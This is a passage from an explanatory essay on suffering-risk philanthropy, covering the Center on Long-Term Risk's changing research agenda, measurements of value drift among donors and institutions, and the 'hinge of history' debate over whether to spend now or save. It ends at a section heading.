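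The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that Taylor left in August 2025 for Forethought, another research organisation, because she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR wrote that departures over two years had forced it to neglect community building. It concentrated on personas and SPIs, supported by "strategic readiness" research on when it would be safe to intervene. By summer 2026 it had narrowed the persona work to malevolent personas, with six of its eight summer fellows working on that research and one on SPIs.

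### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Some of the work that CLR gave up continued at the Center for Reducing Suffering, where Baumann was working by 2020. The Center published *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025), which recommends acting on broad risk factors, including fanaticism, narrow moral concern and sadism among powerful people. People can promote cooperation without knowing which catastrophe it will prevent, just as a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Ajantaival also expects risk factors to make each other worse, in which case it would be better to keep all of them fairly low than to eliminate one and ignore the rest.

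Like CLR's, Ajantaival's list of promising work includes AI safety and safeguards against malevolence. But it also includes building a movement and persuading society to care more about suffering, which is close to the advocacy that EAF cut back. So not everyone in the field shared the view behind CLR's decision. Ajantaival also warns against premature action, because an effort that increased suffering risks could be the worst thing a person ever does.

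A broad programme is less likely to become obsolete than a specific one. A group that promotes cooperation for 20 years will rarely have to change its goals because of new AI systems, but stable goals are little evidence that its work helped. Broad social change is also slow, which FRI's staff saw as its weakness in 2015. The two organisations are not independent test cases, because Tomasik advises both and Baumann sat on CLR's board in 2021 and 2022.

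### Was the early work premature?

These changes alone are weak evidence that CLR should have saved its money until it knew what to do. Suppose someone starts by giving equal weight to three explanations: the early work was premature, the early work taught CLR what to do next, or CLR changed because its staff, its funders and AI changed. If this many changes had a 90% chance of happening under the first explanation and an 80% chance under each of the others, learning about them would raise the probability that the work was premature from 33% to only 36%. In practice, all three explanations may be partly true.

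CLR also worked mostly indirectly, by doing research, recruiting people and advising funders, which is close to what Ord recommended for an early period. The record can be used to judge whether this capacity building was worthwhile, but it contains few direct attempts to reduce suffering risks, so it is little help in judging whether such attempts came too early.

To separate the explanations, one would need to look at how the work developed.

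| Evidence | If early work was premature | If early work produced the learning | If circumstances drove the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of early results | Current projects rarely need them | Current projects depend on them, and nobody else had found them | Use depends on who stayed |
| Timing of changes | They follow the failure of early assumptions | They follow particular findings | They follow departures, grants or new kinds of AI |
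| People who start later | They catch up without the early work | They need it or repeat its mistakes | They make similar choices under similar conditions |

Work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is the best argument for acting early in order to learn. The 2026 agenda builds on papers that build on an idea from 2016, and each stage revealed problems that the next one tried to solve. Much of this work had to happen in sequence, like the construction of Ord's skyscraper. However, CLR notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, independently thought of something similar to surrogate goals. A group that waited might have got the basic idea without working on it, though perhaps not the proofs or the study of how SPIs could fail.

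FRI's early years contributed much less to the persona research. Several of the people who worked on the emergent-misalignment research came from outside CLR, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon did follow-up studies, so this research clearly did not require a long history of work on suffering risks. CLR's background may explain why it now concentrates on spite and sadism. If other safety groups begin to study those traits just as closely without drawing on CLR's work, that would suggest the early years added little here.

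Many of the changes coincided with events unrelated to research findings. Illness delayed the malevolence work, lack of money forced cuts in 2022, and the 2025 agenda came soon after a change of leadership. The shift away from advocacy is harder to explain, because EAF wanted better relations with other longtermists and major funders but also believed that research mattered more. The 2015 paper gives that belief some support, since FRI's staff already favoured fail-safe AI and doubted that values would spread in time. The paper also promised follow-up documents comparing the candidate paths. If CLR published these with their dates, readers could see how much its rankings changed before and after the Open Philanthropy grant. Outside reviewers could also assess CLR's unpublished research. In 2021 CLR acknowledged that it had no systematic evaluation of its research, especially by external peers.

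Some of what CLR learned may count against its whole approach. In 2015 FRI's staff wrote that short-term work would become more attractive if years of research failed to make the far future clearer. Ten years later, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Clifton, DiGiovanni, Macé and Sylvester Kollin explored the view that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about, and argued that this favours helping in the near term. CLR has not adopted that conclusion as its strategy. If it did, the useful lesson of the early research would be that much of the later research was a mistake.

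A fair test would also compare what CLR did with what a saver could do now. CLR and EAF budgeted about $3.7 million for 2019 to 2021, which at a 5% return would have grown to about $5 million by 2026. That could pay for a lot of research on language models, which barely existed when EAF made its 2019 plans. It would help less quickly with SPIs, because CLR mainly lacks people who understand the subject, and training them takes time. But this shortage also counts against the early capacity building, since CLR and its predecessor had been recruiting since 2013. In 2022 alone, CLR spoke to more than 150 potential contributors and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable.

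## 2018–2021: Measuring the loss of commitment over time

Recruiting and training people is a way of saving only if they still care about the cause years later. The same goes for money that a donor keeps in a personal account and plans to give away. Before 2018, the effective altruism movement had very little data on how long such commitments last.

### How long individuals stay

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018), who had worked for four of the movement's organisations, reported how many of 38 acquaintances had kept their level of commitment after five years. All had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a giving pledge or running a local group. Savoie divided them by how central altruism was to their lives, using donations of 50% and 10% of income as rough labels. After five years, nine of the 16 people in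 the 50% group were still at that level, as were eight of the 22 in the 10% group. These losses are equivalent to 11% and 18% a year.

Savoie counted any clear fall in involvement as drift. Most of the seven people who left the 50% group had only moved down to 10%. About two had given up altogether, which is 2.6% a year. The sample is small and leaves out anyone Savoie had lost touch with. This probably understates the losses, because friendships with people who leave a movement tend to fade.

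The Effective Altruism Survey, an online questionnaire open to anyone in the movement, covers far more people but doesn't follow individuals. About 1,500 people answered it in 2014. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014. Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) treated the difference as an estimate of drop-out, which gives a loss of 41% over four years, or 12% a year. This method counts people who were merely tired of surveys as having left. It also misses some real departures, because some of the 885 had never answered the 2014 survey.

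Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought these figures were too gloomy for the movement's core. In *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, Todd (2020) counted people as dropping out only if they had both left the community and stopped doing work that it considers high-impact. Of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011, three had dropped out after nine years. Of the 69 people on the guest list for the Centre's 2014 retreat, about 10 had dropped out after six years, as had one of the 24 speakers. Todd and his colleagues relied largely on what they knew about each person and counted anyone still keeping a giving pledge as involved, so they could easily have missed people who had lost most of their interest.

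Todd also looked at about 27 people who had made major career changes with help from 80,000 Hours. None had dropped out after an average of two years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 5% of such people left every year, a group of that size would have about a 6% chance of losing no one over two years.

The largest sample comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. In 2014 it estimated, very roughly, that 5% of members stopped each year. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, used ten years of records and found that about 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but only 29% did so five years later.

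Pledgers don't have to record their donations, so some who seem to have stopped are still giving. Whitfield's team surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of those 48 said they had donated. The team then followed up with 50 of the people who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, which was always zero, and two more said they had donated but gave no amount. If the six are typical, about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Most people who answered the follow-up still meant to give in future or had no income that year, so some of these lapses may be temporary.

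Very few people formally quit. In Giving What We Can's database, 103 of roughly 8,000 pledges ended in 2023 and 2024, or about 0.6% a year. An organisation that counts only formal resignations will badly underestimate its losses.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers stop giving even faster than Whitfield estimated, but that those who continue give more over time. It still estimated that an average pledger donates about $100,000 over a lifetime. Counting the people who leave may therefore exaggerate the loss to a movement that is saving money.

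The table applies the break-even rule to these results, with the same 30-year wait, return and risk of loss as before. A value above 1 means leverage has to grow for waiting to be better than acting now.

| Group | Measured loss | Yearly rate | Break-even leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 10% group | 64% cut back in 5 years | 18% | 116 |
| Whitfield's pledgers | 51% fewer recording after 5 years | 13% | 20 |
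| Effective Altruism Survey | 41% in 4 years | 12% | 14 |
| Savoie's 50% group | 44% cut back in 5 years | 11% | 8.5 |
| Pledgers, 2014 estimate | 5% a year | 5% | 1.3 |
| Todd's retreat guests | 14% dropped out in 6 years | 2.6% | 0.59 |
| Todd's 2011 team | 18% dropped out in 9 years | 2.1% | 0.51 |
| Todd's retreat speakers | 4% dropped out in 6 years | 0.7% | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that people go on leaving at the same rate for 30 years, and the pledge data suggest that they don't. Whitfield fitted this curve to the share of pledgers who record a donation $t$ years after their first year:

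$$P(t) = 0.278 + (0.594 - 0.278)\times(1-0.48)^t.$$

The share falls from 59% to 44% after one year and 36% after two, then levels off at about 28%. If it stays there, almost half as many people will be giving after 30 years as in the first year, and the break-even ratio is 0.57, compared with 20 under the constant rate. The same records can therefore support either strategy, depending on what happens after the first decade, which nobody has observed yet.

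Todd also expected losses to slow. For the most committed members, he suggested that 10% might cut back in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following 20. About 71% would remain after 30 years, and the break-even ratio would be 0.38. But most members were under 35 in 2020, so there was little evidence about how children, mortgages and middle age would affect their commitment. Todd also left out the chance that the whole movement might collapse, and noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. One came in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and the movement lost one of its largest donors.

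Donors can't easily tell which row of the table they belong in. Most of the people who had drifted told Savoie that they used to be very confident they would stay altruistic. People in the movement whom Jurczyk (2020) interviewed for an undergraduate thesis, *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA*, likewise expected value drift to affect others more than themselves. How long a donor has been giving is probably a better guide than confidence. A donor who has given for ten years has more reason to expect to continue than one who took a pledge last month.

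For suffering risks, all of these figures are likely too optimistic. Savoie did not count a change of cause as drift, so someone who moved their donations from AI research to malaria nets counts as retained. Todd would likewise have counted a researcher who left the Center on Long-Term Risk for another longtermist organisation as still involved. None of the samples measures how often people make such moves. If 2% a year give up on altruism and another 4% a year turn to other causes, the break-even ratio rises from 0.49 to about 1.7, and waiting is worse unless leverage grows.

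### How long institutions keep their aims

A donor can give the money to an institution instead. In 2020, Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, tried to estimate the philanthropic discount rate by estimating each of its parts.

| Reason to discount | Dickens's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001–0.2% |
| Advanced AI makes money useless | 0.001–3% |
| Expropriation | 0–0.05% |
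| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% |
| Changes in giving opportunities | −10% to +10% |

The figure for expropriation comes from stock-market history. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China had seized investors' assets nationwide since 1900. The 0.5% for institutions rests on much weaker evidence, which Philip Trammell gathered in what he called a cursory look at foundations from the past thousand years that were meant to last. It combines drift with expropriation. Dickens put the total for an institution at 0.5–2.3%, excluding changes in opportunities. The upper figures in the table add up to about 3.75%, and the overlap between extinction and AI explains only a little of the gap.

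These numbers affect how fast a funder should spend. Dickens used a result from the economist Frank Ramsey: if each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, a sole funder should spend a share of its capital each year equal to its discount rate. An institution with a rate of 0.5% would therefore spend a much smaller share each year than an individual with a rate of 10%. Under the break-even rule, if drift and expropriation have a combined rate of 0.5%, waiting 30 years is better unless leverage falls by almost three-quarters.

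Changes in opportunities could outweigh every other factor. Dickens thought that people in neglected fields might learn so fast that the whole discount rate was negative, which would favour spending very little until the learning slowed down. The AI estimate is out of date, since its upper end came from forecasters who gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2043. An even chance within five years would be about 13% a year, but only part of that would count towards the discount rate, because money might still be useful after human-level AI arrives.

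Dickens later tried to check the total against the behavior of ordinary investors, whose returns and spending should in theory show how heavily they discount the future. Using market data from 16 countries since 1870, Dickens found that the median estimate ranged from about 4% to −2% a year, depending on how much investors were assumed to dislike risk, and concluded that the method could not give a reliable rate.

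A reader made the more serious objection to the 0.5% that institutions often survive by changing what they stand for. The Catholic Church has lasted for many centuries, but it no longer promotes the same things it did in the eleventh. A count of surviving institutions measures how long the name and the money last, but a founder who cares about suffering risks needs the aims to last too.

The Ford Foundation is the usual example of an institution that kept its money but moved away from its founders' aims. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 with $25,000. It helped the family avoid a large estate tax while keeping control of the company. After both men had died, it owned about 90% of Ford Motor's shares, all of them non-voting. In 1950 the trustees turned a mostly local charity into a national and international one, working on peace, democracy, education and the economy.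 It later became a major supporter of civil rights groups and public-interest lawyers. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned from the board at the end of 1976, complaining that the foundation depended on capitalism but hardly reflected this in its work.

This was less clearly value drift than people who cite it tend to assume. The charter required only scientific, educational and charitable work for the public welfare, and the trustees did nothing that obviously broke it. Henry Ford II was leading the foundation when it adopted the new programme. The case does show how little a broad charter protects a founder's unwritten views. But people picked it as an example because the foundation had changed, so it can't be used to estimate a rate of drift.

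John M. Olin, who made a fortune in chemicals and ammunition, wanted his foundation to stay committed to his aims after his death. He set it up in 1953, but gave it a clear purpose, defending free enterprise, only after armed students occupied a building at Cornell, his old university, in 1969. He chose trustees and staff who shared that aim, made the former Treasury secretary William Simon its president, and asked them to spend everything within a generation of his death. Olin died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million. Its grants helped to establish the economic analysis of law in leading American law schools, and supported the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, from its early years.

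The foundation kept to its founder's aims to the end. But Olin had used both a deadline and hand-picked successors, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Closing also left the recipients with the problem of keeping to those aims, and some of them will outlive the foundation by decades and may change too.

### Why a small movement is more exposed

A funder who wants to reduce suffering risks has far fewer people to choose from than Olin, which could hire from a large conservative movement. Suppose only five people understand a line of research well, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least three of them will leave within five years is about one in three. In a field of 500 people with the same departure rate, the chance of losing most of them that quickly is negligible.

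That calculation assumes that people leave independently of each other, which is optimistic if they all depend on the same funder. A large funder can change researchers' direction without ordering them to, because those who need salaries will move towards whatever related work it starts to fund. In 2020 one funder, Open Philanthropy, controlled more than half of the money in effective altruism. Dickens suggested that large donors divide their assets among several people or institutions with the same values to reduce this danger.

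Splitting the money among several funds makes total failure less likely, but it doesn't increase the expected amount that serves the original purpose. If the chance of drift is 2% a year, a single fund has a 45% chance of losing its aims over 30 years, while five independent funds have only a 2% chance of all losing them. But in a small movement, the five boards might well consist of the same people, read the same arguments and change their minds in the same year.

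Merging with a larger cause is a different danger, because the commitment to reducing suffering can be lost without anyone changing their mind. If 20 people who prioritise suffering join an organisation of 200 who mainly want to prevent extinction, they make up 9% of the staff. The joint organisation may be safer and more respected, but it may also hire for the majority's aim, so that nobody who prioritises suffering replaces the original 20 when they retire.

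### Drift or moral learning?

Some effective altruists think that much of the worry about value drift is confused. They argue that people who learn more should change their minds, and that trying to prevent this would preserve their current mistakes. Founders of a fund for suffering risks have reason to take this seriously, since they could be wrong about which minds can suffer or whether anyone can predict what would help.

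A change in beliefs is different from a change in what someone would care about given the same beliefs. A researcher might stop working on suffering risks because new arguments convinced them that nobody can foresee the effects of such work. They still want to prevent as much suffering as possible, and their earlier self would probably accept the decision after hearing the arguments. Another researcher might take a better-paid job, stop seeing their old colleagues and, without being swayed by any argument, find after two years that the subject no longer moves them.

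Real cases are often mixed, because people are good at finding arguments for what suits them. One check is to write down in advance what evidence would justify a change of aims, then see whether it turned up. Another is to ask whether the person would have found the same argument convincing if it had meant losing their job instead of keeping it. A third is to put the argument to people who still hold the old view and have no stake in the outcome. If those people can't see why it should matter, drift is the more likely explanation.

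Most of the reasons people give for drifting don't seem to involve learning. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members, most of whom said their values had not changed much. Those who reported a change often attributed it to losing touch with the community, burnout or competing values. Of these, only competing values could easily involve a considered change of mind. The study can't reliably show how much drift comes from learning, because it had so few interviews and few of them covered people who had left for good.

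The split can greatly change the break-even ratio. If half of a 10% drift rate is learning, the harmful part is 5%, and the ratio falls from 6.3 to about 1.25. Learning would have to account for about 57% of the changes for waiting to break even at constant leverage.

### What donors can do about it

A binding charter is the most obvious remedy. It works best when the aim is easy to state and unlikely to become obsolete, and the aim of reducing suffering risks doesn't quite meet either condition. A charter written in 2015 to fund one kind of fail-safe AI design might have ruled out later research on the personalities of language models. One that allowed anything likely to reduce suffering would leave the trustees almost as free as Ford's. A middle course is to define the purpose narrowly, leave the methods open, and empower an outside body to take the trustees to court if they abandon the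 purpose.

Charters can also keep money from being spent when it is needed. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, noted that American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion and spent a tiny fraction of it each year, mostly because agreements with donors limited the rate of spending. If lock-in were approaching, a fund with such a limit could be legally unable to use most of its assets. Any cap on yearly spending should therefore have an exception for emergencies, although trustees who have drifted from the fund's purpose could abuse that too.

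For individuals, Savoie recommended donor-advised funds. The donor gives money irrevocably to the charity that runs the fund, then recommends later where it should go. The donor can no longer spend the money on a wedding or a bigger house, but can still recommend a grant to an opera company. The fund therefore protects against selfishness much better than against a change of cause. A donor worried about changing causes could name a co-adviser who must agree to any recommendation, if the charity allows it.

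Savoie gave similar advice about careers. Someone afraid of drifting might study development economics instead of general economics, since it leads to fewer purely commercial jobs. This gives up option value in exchange for commitment. It makes less sense for a person who expects to change their mind for good reasons, or who would specialise in work that AI might soon take over.

A spending deadline limits how long drift can build up. With 2% drift a year, a fund has a 63% chance of keeping its aims for 23 years, the time between Olin's death and the closure of his foundation, but only a 13% chance of keeping them for a century. If it spends evenly over the 23 years, about 80% of the money can be expected to serve the original purpose. However, a fixed date may turn out to be wrong. A fund that opened today on Olin's schedule would still hold money in the late 2040s, which could be long after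 the decisions it was meant to influence. A very short deadline might force it to fund weak projects because too few people were available to run good ones.

Training successors addresses the shortage of people directly. Twenty of the 24 speakers at the 2014 retreat were working for effective altruism organisations six years later, and Todd thought that friends and colleagues in the movement were a major reason why people stayed. But the most committed people may be the ones who take such jobs and make such friends, so hiring someone won't necessarily make them stay as long. Founders can also confuse loyalty with good judgement and pick successors who would never notice a mistake in the original plan. And training takes experienced people away from research, which is a serious loss in a field where those able to teach are mostly the same few who do the work.

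## 2019–2023: Whether the present is an unusually influential time

Even a fund that keeps its money and its aims can lose by waiting if each dollar has less influence later. Many longtermists expect this, because they think people alive now have a rare chance to shape the whole future. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present "the hinge of history" and thought that acting wisely over the next few centuries would get humanity through its most dangerous period.

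People who agree with Parfit usually have one of two reasons. Some think humanity has become able to destroy itself before learning how to prevent that. Others think AI will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. The second reason matters more for suffering risks, because lock-in could make vast suffering permanent.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill estimated a probability of between 0.1% and 1% that we are. He had the impression that many longtermists put it above 30%. In a longer version of the argument, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he concluded that altruists should generally invest their resources instead of trying to do good immediately.

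### What counts as influence

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone living then spends it on direct work. Applied to suffering risks, this is leverage. If you could give the same extra resources to a longtermist in 1700 or to one today, and either would have to spend them on direct work, the time you would choose is the more influential one. Investing money and recruiting other altruists don't count as direct work, because the comparison is meant to help decide whether to do those things instead.

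On this definition, an eventful century can have little influence. More may have depended on the 20th century than on the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so one altruist might have achieved more then. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it also had little influence in MacAskill's sense. Even just before a lock-in, one more donor adds little if others have already funded everything useful. The most influential time for preventing suffering may differ from the most influential time for other aims.

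### A very low starting probability

MacAskill's first argument starts from a prior, the probability someone should assign before looking at any evidence about the present. If civilisation lasts for $n$ centuries, exactly one of them is the most influential, so each has a $1/n$ chance of being that one. In 2019 he supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. That possibility alone adds 100 million years, or a million centuries, to its expected length, which suggests a prior of 1 in a million. People in later centuries have fewer future people to affect, so he also tried counting only the first tenth of those million centuries, which gives 1 in 100,000.

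Evidence can raise a low prior. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill assumed that people living at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in 1 of every 100 other centuries would see equally convincing signs. This gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. By comparison, a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3.

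People have often mistakenly seen signs that their own time was unusually important. Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill compares the claim that we live at the most important time ever to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely from a shuffled pack, but a perfect one suggests that nobody shuffled it. He thinks someone who reaches such a conclusion about their own time should likewise first suspect their reasoning.

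In a comment on MacAskill's post, Carl Shulman pointed out that the same prior also counts against saving. If money can compound over very long periods, the first people able to save it for future altruists are in an extraordinary position too, because almost everyone who ever lives will come later and have less time for their investments to grow. A low prior on being special therefore can't settle whether to spend or invest.

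### Ord's alternative

Toby Ord thought MacAskill had started from the wrong prior. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and if one happens early, it rules out later ones. Early periods should therefore get more weight. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the outset, and the event has not happened in the first $n$ periods, its probability in the next one is

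$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord then argued for measuring history in people instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the probability to about 5%. He preferred a variant that treats very high and very low chances as more likely than middling ones, which halves both probabilities.

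The table applies the same evidence to each prior.

| Starting point | Prior for this century | With a Bayes factor of 3 | With a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, first tenth only | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| Ord, counting people, his preferred variant | 1 in 40 | 7% | 72% |
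| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% |

With a Bayes factor of 100, the probability ranges from 0.01% to 84%, depending only on the prior. MacAskill replied that the two priors are about different claims. Ord's gives the chance of lock-in or extinction this century, but the century would not be influential if people were unable to affect such an event, which might be the case. Ord's prior also depends on when the count begins, and would be roughly 1 in 5 if it began with the industrial revolution, about 2.6 centuries ago.

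Ord's rule also fits the past poorly. With time counted in centuries, it implies that humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without lock-in or extinction. Ord admitted that this reflected poorly on his prior, but he didn't think it ruled the prior out.

Someone unsure which prior to use might give Ord's a 10% weight and MacAskill's 90%. Before accounting for the past, this gives a starting probability of about 0.5%, thousands of times higher than MacAskill's. The absence of lock-in or extinction so far is evidence for MacAskill's prior, which made it almost certain. Even counting people, Ord's gave it only about a 1 in 21 chance. Updating on this lowers the starting probability to about 0.03%, and a Bayes factor of 100 then raises it to only 2.6%. When MacAskill raised this problem, Ord accepted that it would weaken or remove the advantage of mixing the priors.

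### The chance of a short future

MacAskill's first calculation also mistakenly divided one by the expected number of centuries. Mogensen (2022) explained in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the correct method is to calculate $1/N$ for each possible number of centuries $N$ and then take the average. William Kiely had raised a similar point in the comments in 2019.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, and a 90% chance that civilisation lasts a million centuries. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, so MacAskill's method gives a prior of roughly 1 in 900,000 that this century is the most influential of those remaining. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining, so the correct prior is just over 10%.

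MacAskill responded by considering only long futures, since those are the ones longtermists most want to affect. His 2020 version asks whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation with an astronomical number of people still to come. Mogensen objects that this changes the question. If we knew that humanity had such a future, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, yet many people who believe the present is unusually influential consider preventing extinction urgent.

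The restriction makes more sense for suffering risks. Suffering on a cosmic scale generally needs a long future, so a donor trying to prevent it can give little weight to cases where civilisation soon ends. If AI systems survived human extinction and spread, the danger would remain, but those cases count as long futures too. A high probability of extinction is therefore weak evidence that the present is an unusually good time to reduce suffering risks.

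### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women had a lower moral standing than men. Such a person could not have known how long humanity might survive or made reasonable guesses about how to help, so MacAskill thinks we should want them to pass their resources on to us. The same applies, less clearly, to someone in 1970, before scientists had described nuclear winter and philosophers had seriously studied the ethics of creating future people. If later generations improve on us in the same way, we should pass resources on to them.

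The comparison with 1970 is open to doubt. MacAskill wrote that altruists a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or engineered diseases. Shulman replied that pioneers such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann had discussed the possibility of advanced AI, and that scientists had worried about germ warfare for much of the 20th century. MacAskill then said this claim was too strong and probably wrong. Shulman thought 1960 might have been a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work on these risks, because a person can achieve far more by helping found a field than by making an existing one 1% larger.

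Few people work on suffering risks, so competition has probably reduced leverage less there than in AI safety as a whole. MacAskill's argument therefore fits the field better, provided that people are learning how to reduce these risks and not just discovering more of them.

Mogensen finds the supposed trend poorly supported. MacAskill compares the present with the past at length, but says little about whether people in, say, 1600 had more influence than people in 1200. If only the present stands out, there is little trend to extend.

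The definition also leaves the boundary between direct work and investment unclear. MacAskill classes recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but suggests that shaping a society's values through religious institutions in 1600 might have been an exceptional opportunity for direct work. Mogensen sees no reason to draw the line there. Defining investment as anything whose main benefits come much later would not help, because nearly everything longtermists do would then qualify.

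This matters because earlier people affect what later people can do. If investing counts as influence, earlier times could easily be more influential than later ones. MacAskill calculates that money invested at 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold over 200 years. Suppose a donor 200 years ago could achieve only a thousandth as much with direct work as a donor today. By investing and passing the money on, the earlier donor could have had 17 times as much influence.

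Losses would greatly reduce this advantage. With a 0.5% yearly chance of losing the money and 2% yearly value drift, the expected growth over 200 years is only about 110-fold. The earlier donor would then have about a ninth as much influence as a donor today.

Mogensen adds that a rise in the good people can do through direct work would not be enough to favour saving. If the good they could do by investing had risen with it, and the two had always been equal, past experience would suggest that they are equal today and that it makes no difference whether a donor spends or saves.

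### Fast growth and new technology

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in ways that could raise its influence. Everyone lives on one planet and can communicate almost instantly. A given sum of money is also a much larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars.

He considers rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year, a rate it can sustain only briefly by historical standards. Dangerous technologies are also more likely to appear when people are inventing things quickly.

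Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a 10,000-year period around this burst of growth. Dividing that chance equally among the period's 100 centuries gives the present century 0.1%, 1,000 times MacAskill's lower prior, but it gives the next century 0.1% too. As MacAskill says, fast growth is much better evidence that the most influential time will come within a few thousand years than that it is happening now. Fast change can also make people less influential, because it makes long-term plans harder to keep.

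A commenter on MacAskill's post thought that accelerating growth might make this century unusually influential. Over human history, output has grown 10 million- to 100 million-fold, and the growth rate has risen at least 1,000-fold. If the rate rose another tenfold, a single century could contain more growth than all of history before it. The commenter thought the chance of another such acceleration within a century was certainly above 10%. If it happened, someone who saved for 30 years might miss most of the important technological changes, even though 30 years is a tiny part of history.

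MacAskill replied to such arguments that the case for an imminent hinge was still informal. In 2020 he wrote that it generally did not rely on data or on extrapolating trends, and that outside critics had hardly tested it. Careful measurements of AI progress since then can supply some of the missing data, but they are better evidence of when advanced AI will arrive than of whether a donor can change its effects.

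### Acting as if this is the hinge

A donor who doubts that the present is the most influential time might still act as if it were, because a donor who saves through that time permanently misses the best opportunity, while one who spends too early may have plenty of time to save again.

Suppose leverage is 100 at a hinge and 1 at any other time, and that money saved for 30 years grows in expectation to 2.03 times the original sum. With a 2% chance that the hinge is now, spending today has an expected value of 2.98. If there is no chance of a hinge in 30 years, saving is worth 2.03, so under the break-even rule the donor should spend now despite being 98% sure that this is not the hinge.

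But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the hinge comes in 30 years. Saving is then worth about 6.05, twice as much as spending. The argument for acting as if this is the hinge works only if there is some reason to think a hinge is more likely now than later. Spending by mistake is also worse than it first seems, because a donor who starts saving again has lost the growth on the original money and may not have enough when the real hinge arrives.

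Another of MacAskill's readers suggested that altruists should perhaps drop everything else if the chance of a hinge this decade reached 1% and they did not expect it to be that high again for 1,000 years. MacAskill found it hard to imagine evidence that would justify such a belief, because anything that made this decade look important would probably make some of the next 99 look important too. The strongest exception would be evidence of an approaching lock-in, after which people would have little or no influence.

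### The comparison a saver needs

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, examined six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists and added a seventh based on decision theory. They judged each by whether it gave human agency a central place, helped people make decisions, and had implications for how to use resources. None fully met all three criteria. They still thought existential risks called for urgent attention, but recommended studying particular risks and decisions without first trying to show that the present is the most important time in history.

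Donors choosing between spending and saving also need only compare the present with times their savings can reach. They can't send money to the past, and they can't reliably send it a million years ahead. As MacAskill acknowledges, Greg Lewis had made this argument in reply to the 2019 post, limiting the comparison to perhaps the next 1,000 years. MacAskill answered that it would be surprising if we were the most influential people even within that period.

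The restricted claim would be much less surprising. If ten centuries are equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a prior probability of 10%, and a Bayes factor of only 3 raises that to 25%. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, regretted that MacAskill's 2020 argument gives no probabilities for either the full claim or the restricted one. The evidence for the restricted claim may well be weaker, because life on one planet and fast growth could make the next few centuries just as influential as this one.

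A donor can decide whether to spend or save without settling even the restricted claim. Suppose savings double in 30 years. If leverage is 1 today, 0.3 in 30 years and 100 in the year 5000, the present is far from the most influential time. The donor should still spend now, because doubling the money would not make up for the fall in leverage, and the savings are likely to be lost or diverted long before 5000. If leverage is instead 10 today, the highest it will ever be, and 8 in 30 years, the donor should save, because twice the money at slightly lower leverage prevents more suffering.

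## 2020: The case for patience applied to suffering risks

The break-even rule compares spending a sum now with spending it on one later date. A fund can also spend a little every year and invest the rest. The Oxford researcher Philip Trammell worked out how large the yearly share should be, and tentatively concluded that altruists as a group were spending a little too fast. He explained why in a long interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Six months later, Tobias Baumann asked how far the argument applies to suffering risks.

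### Trammell's spending rule

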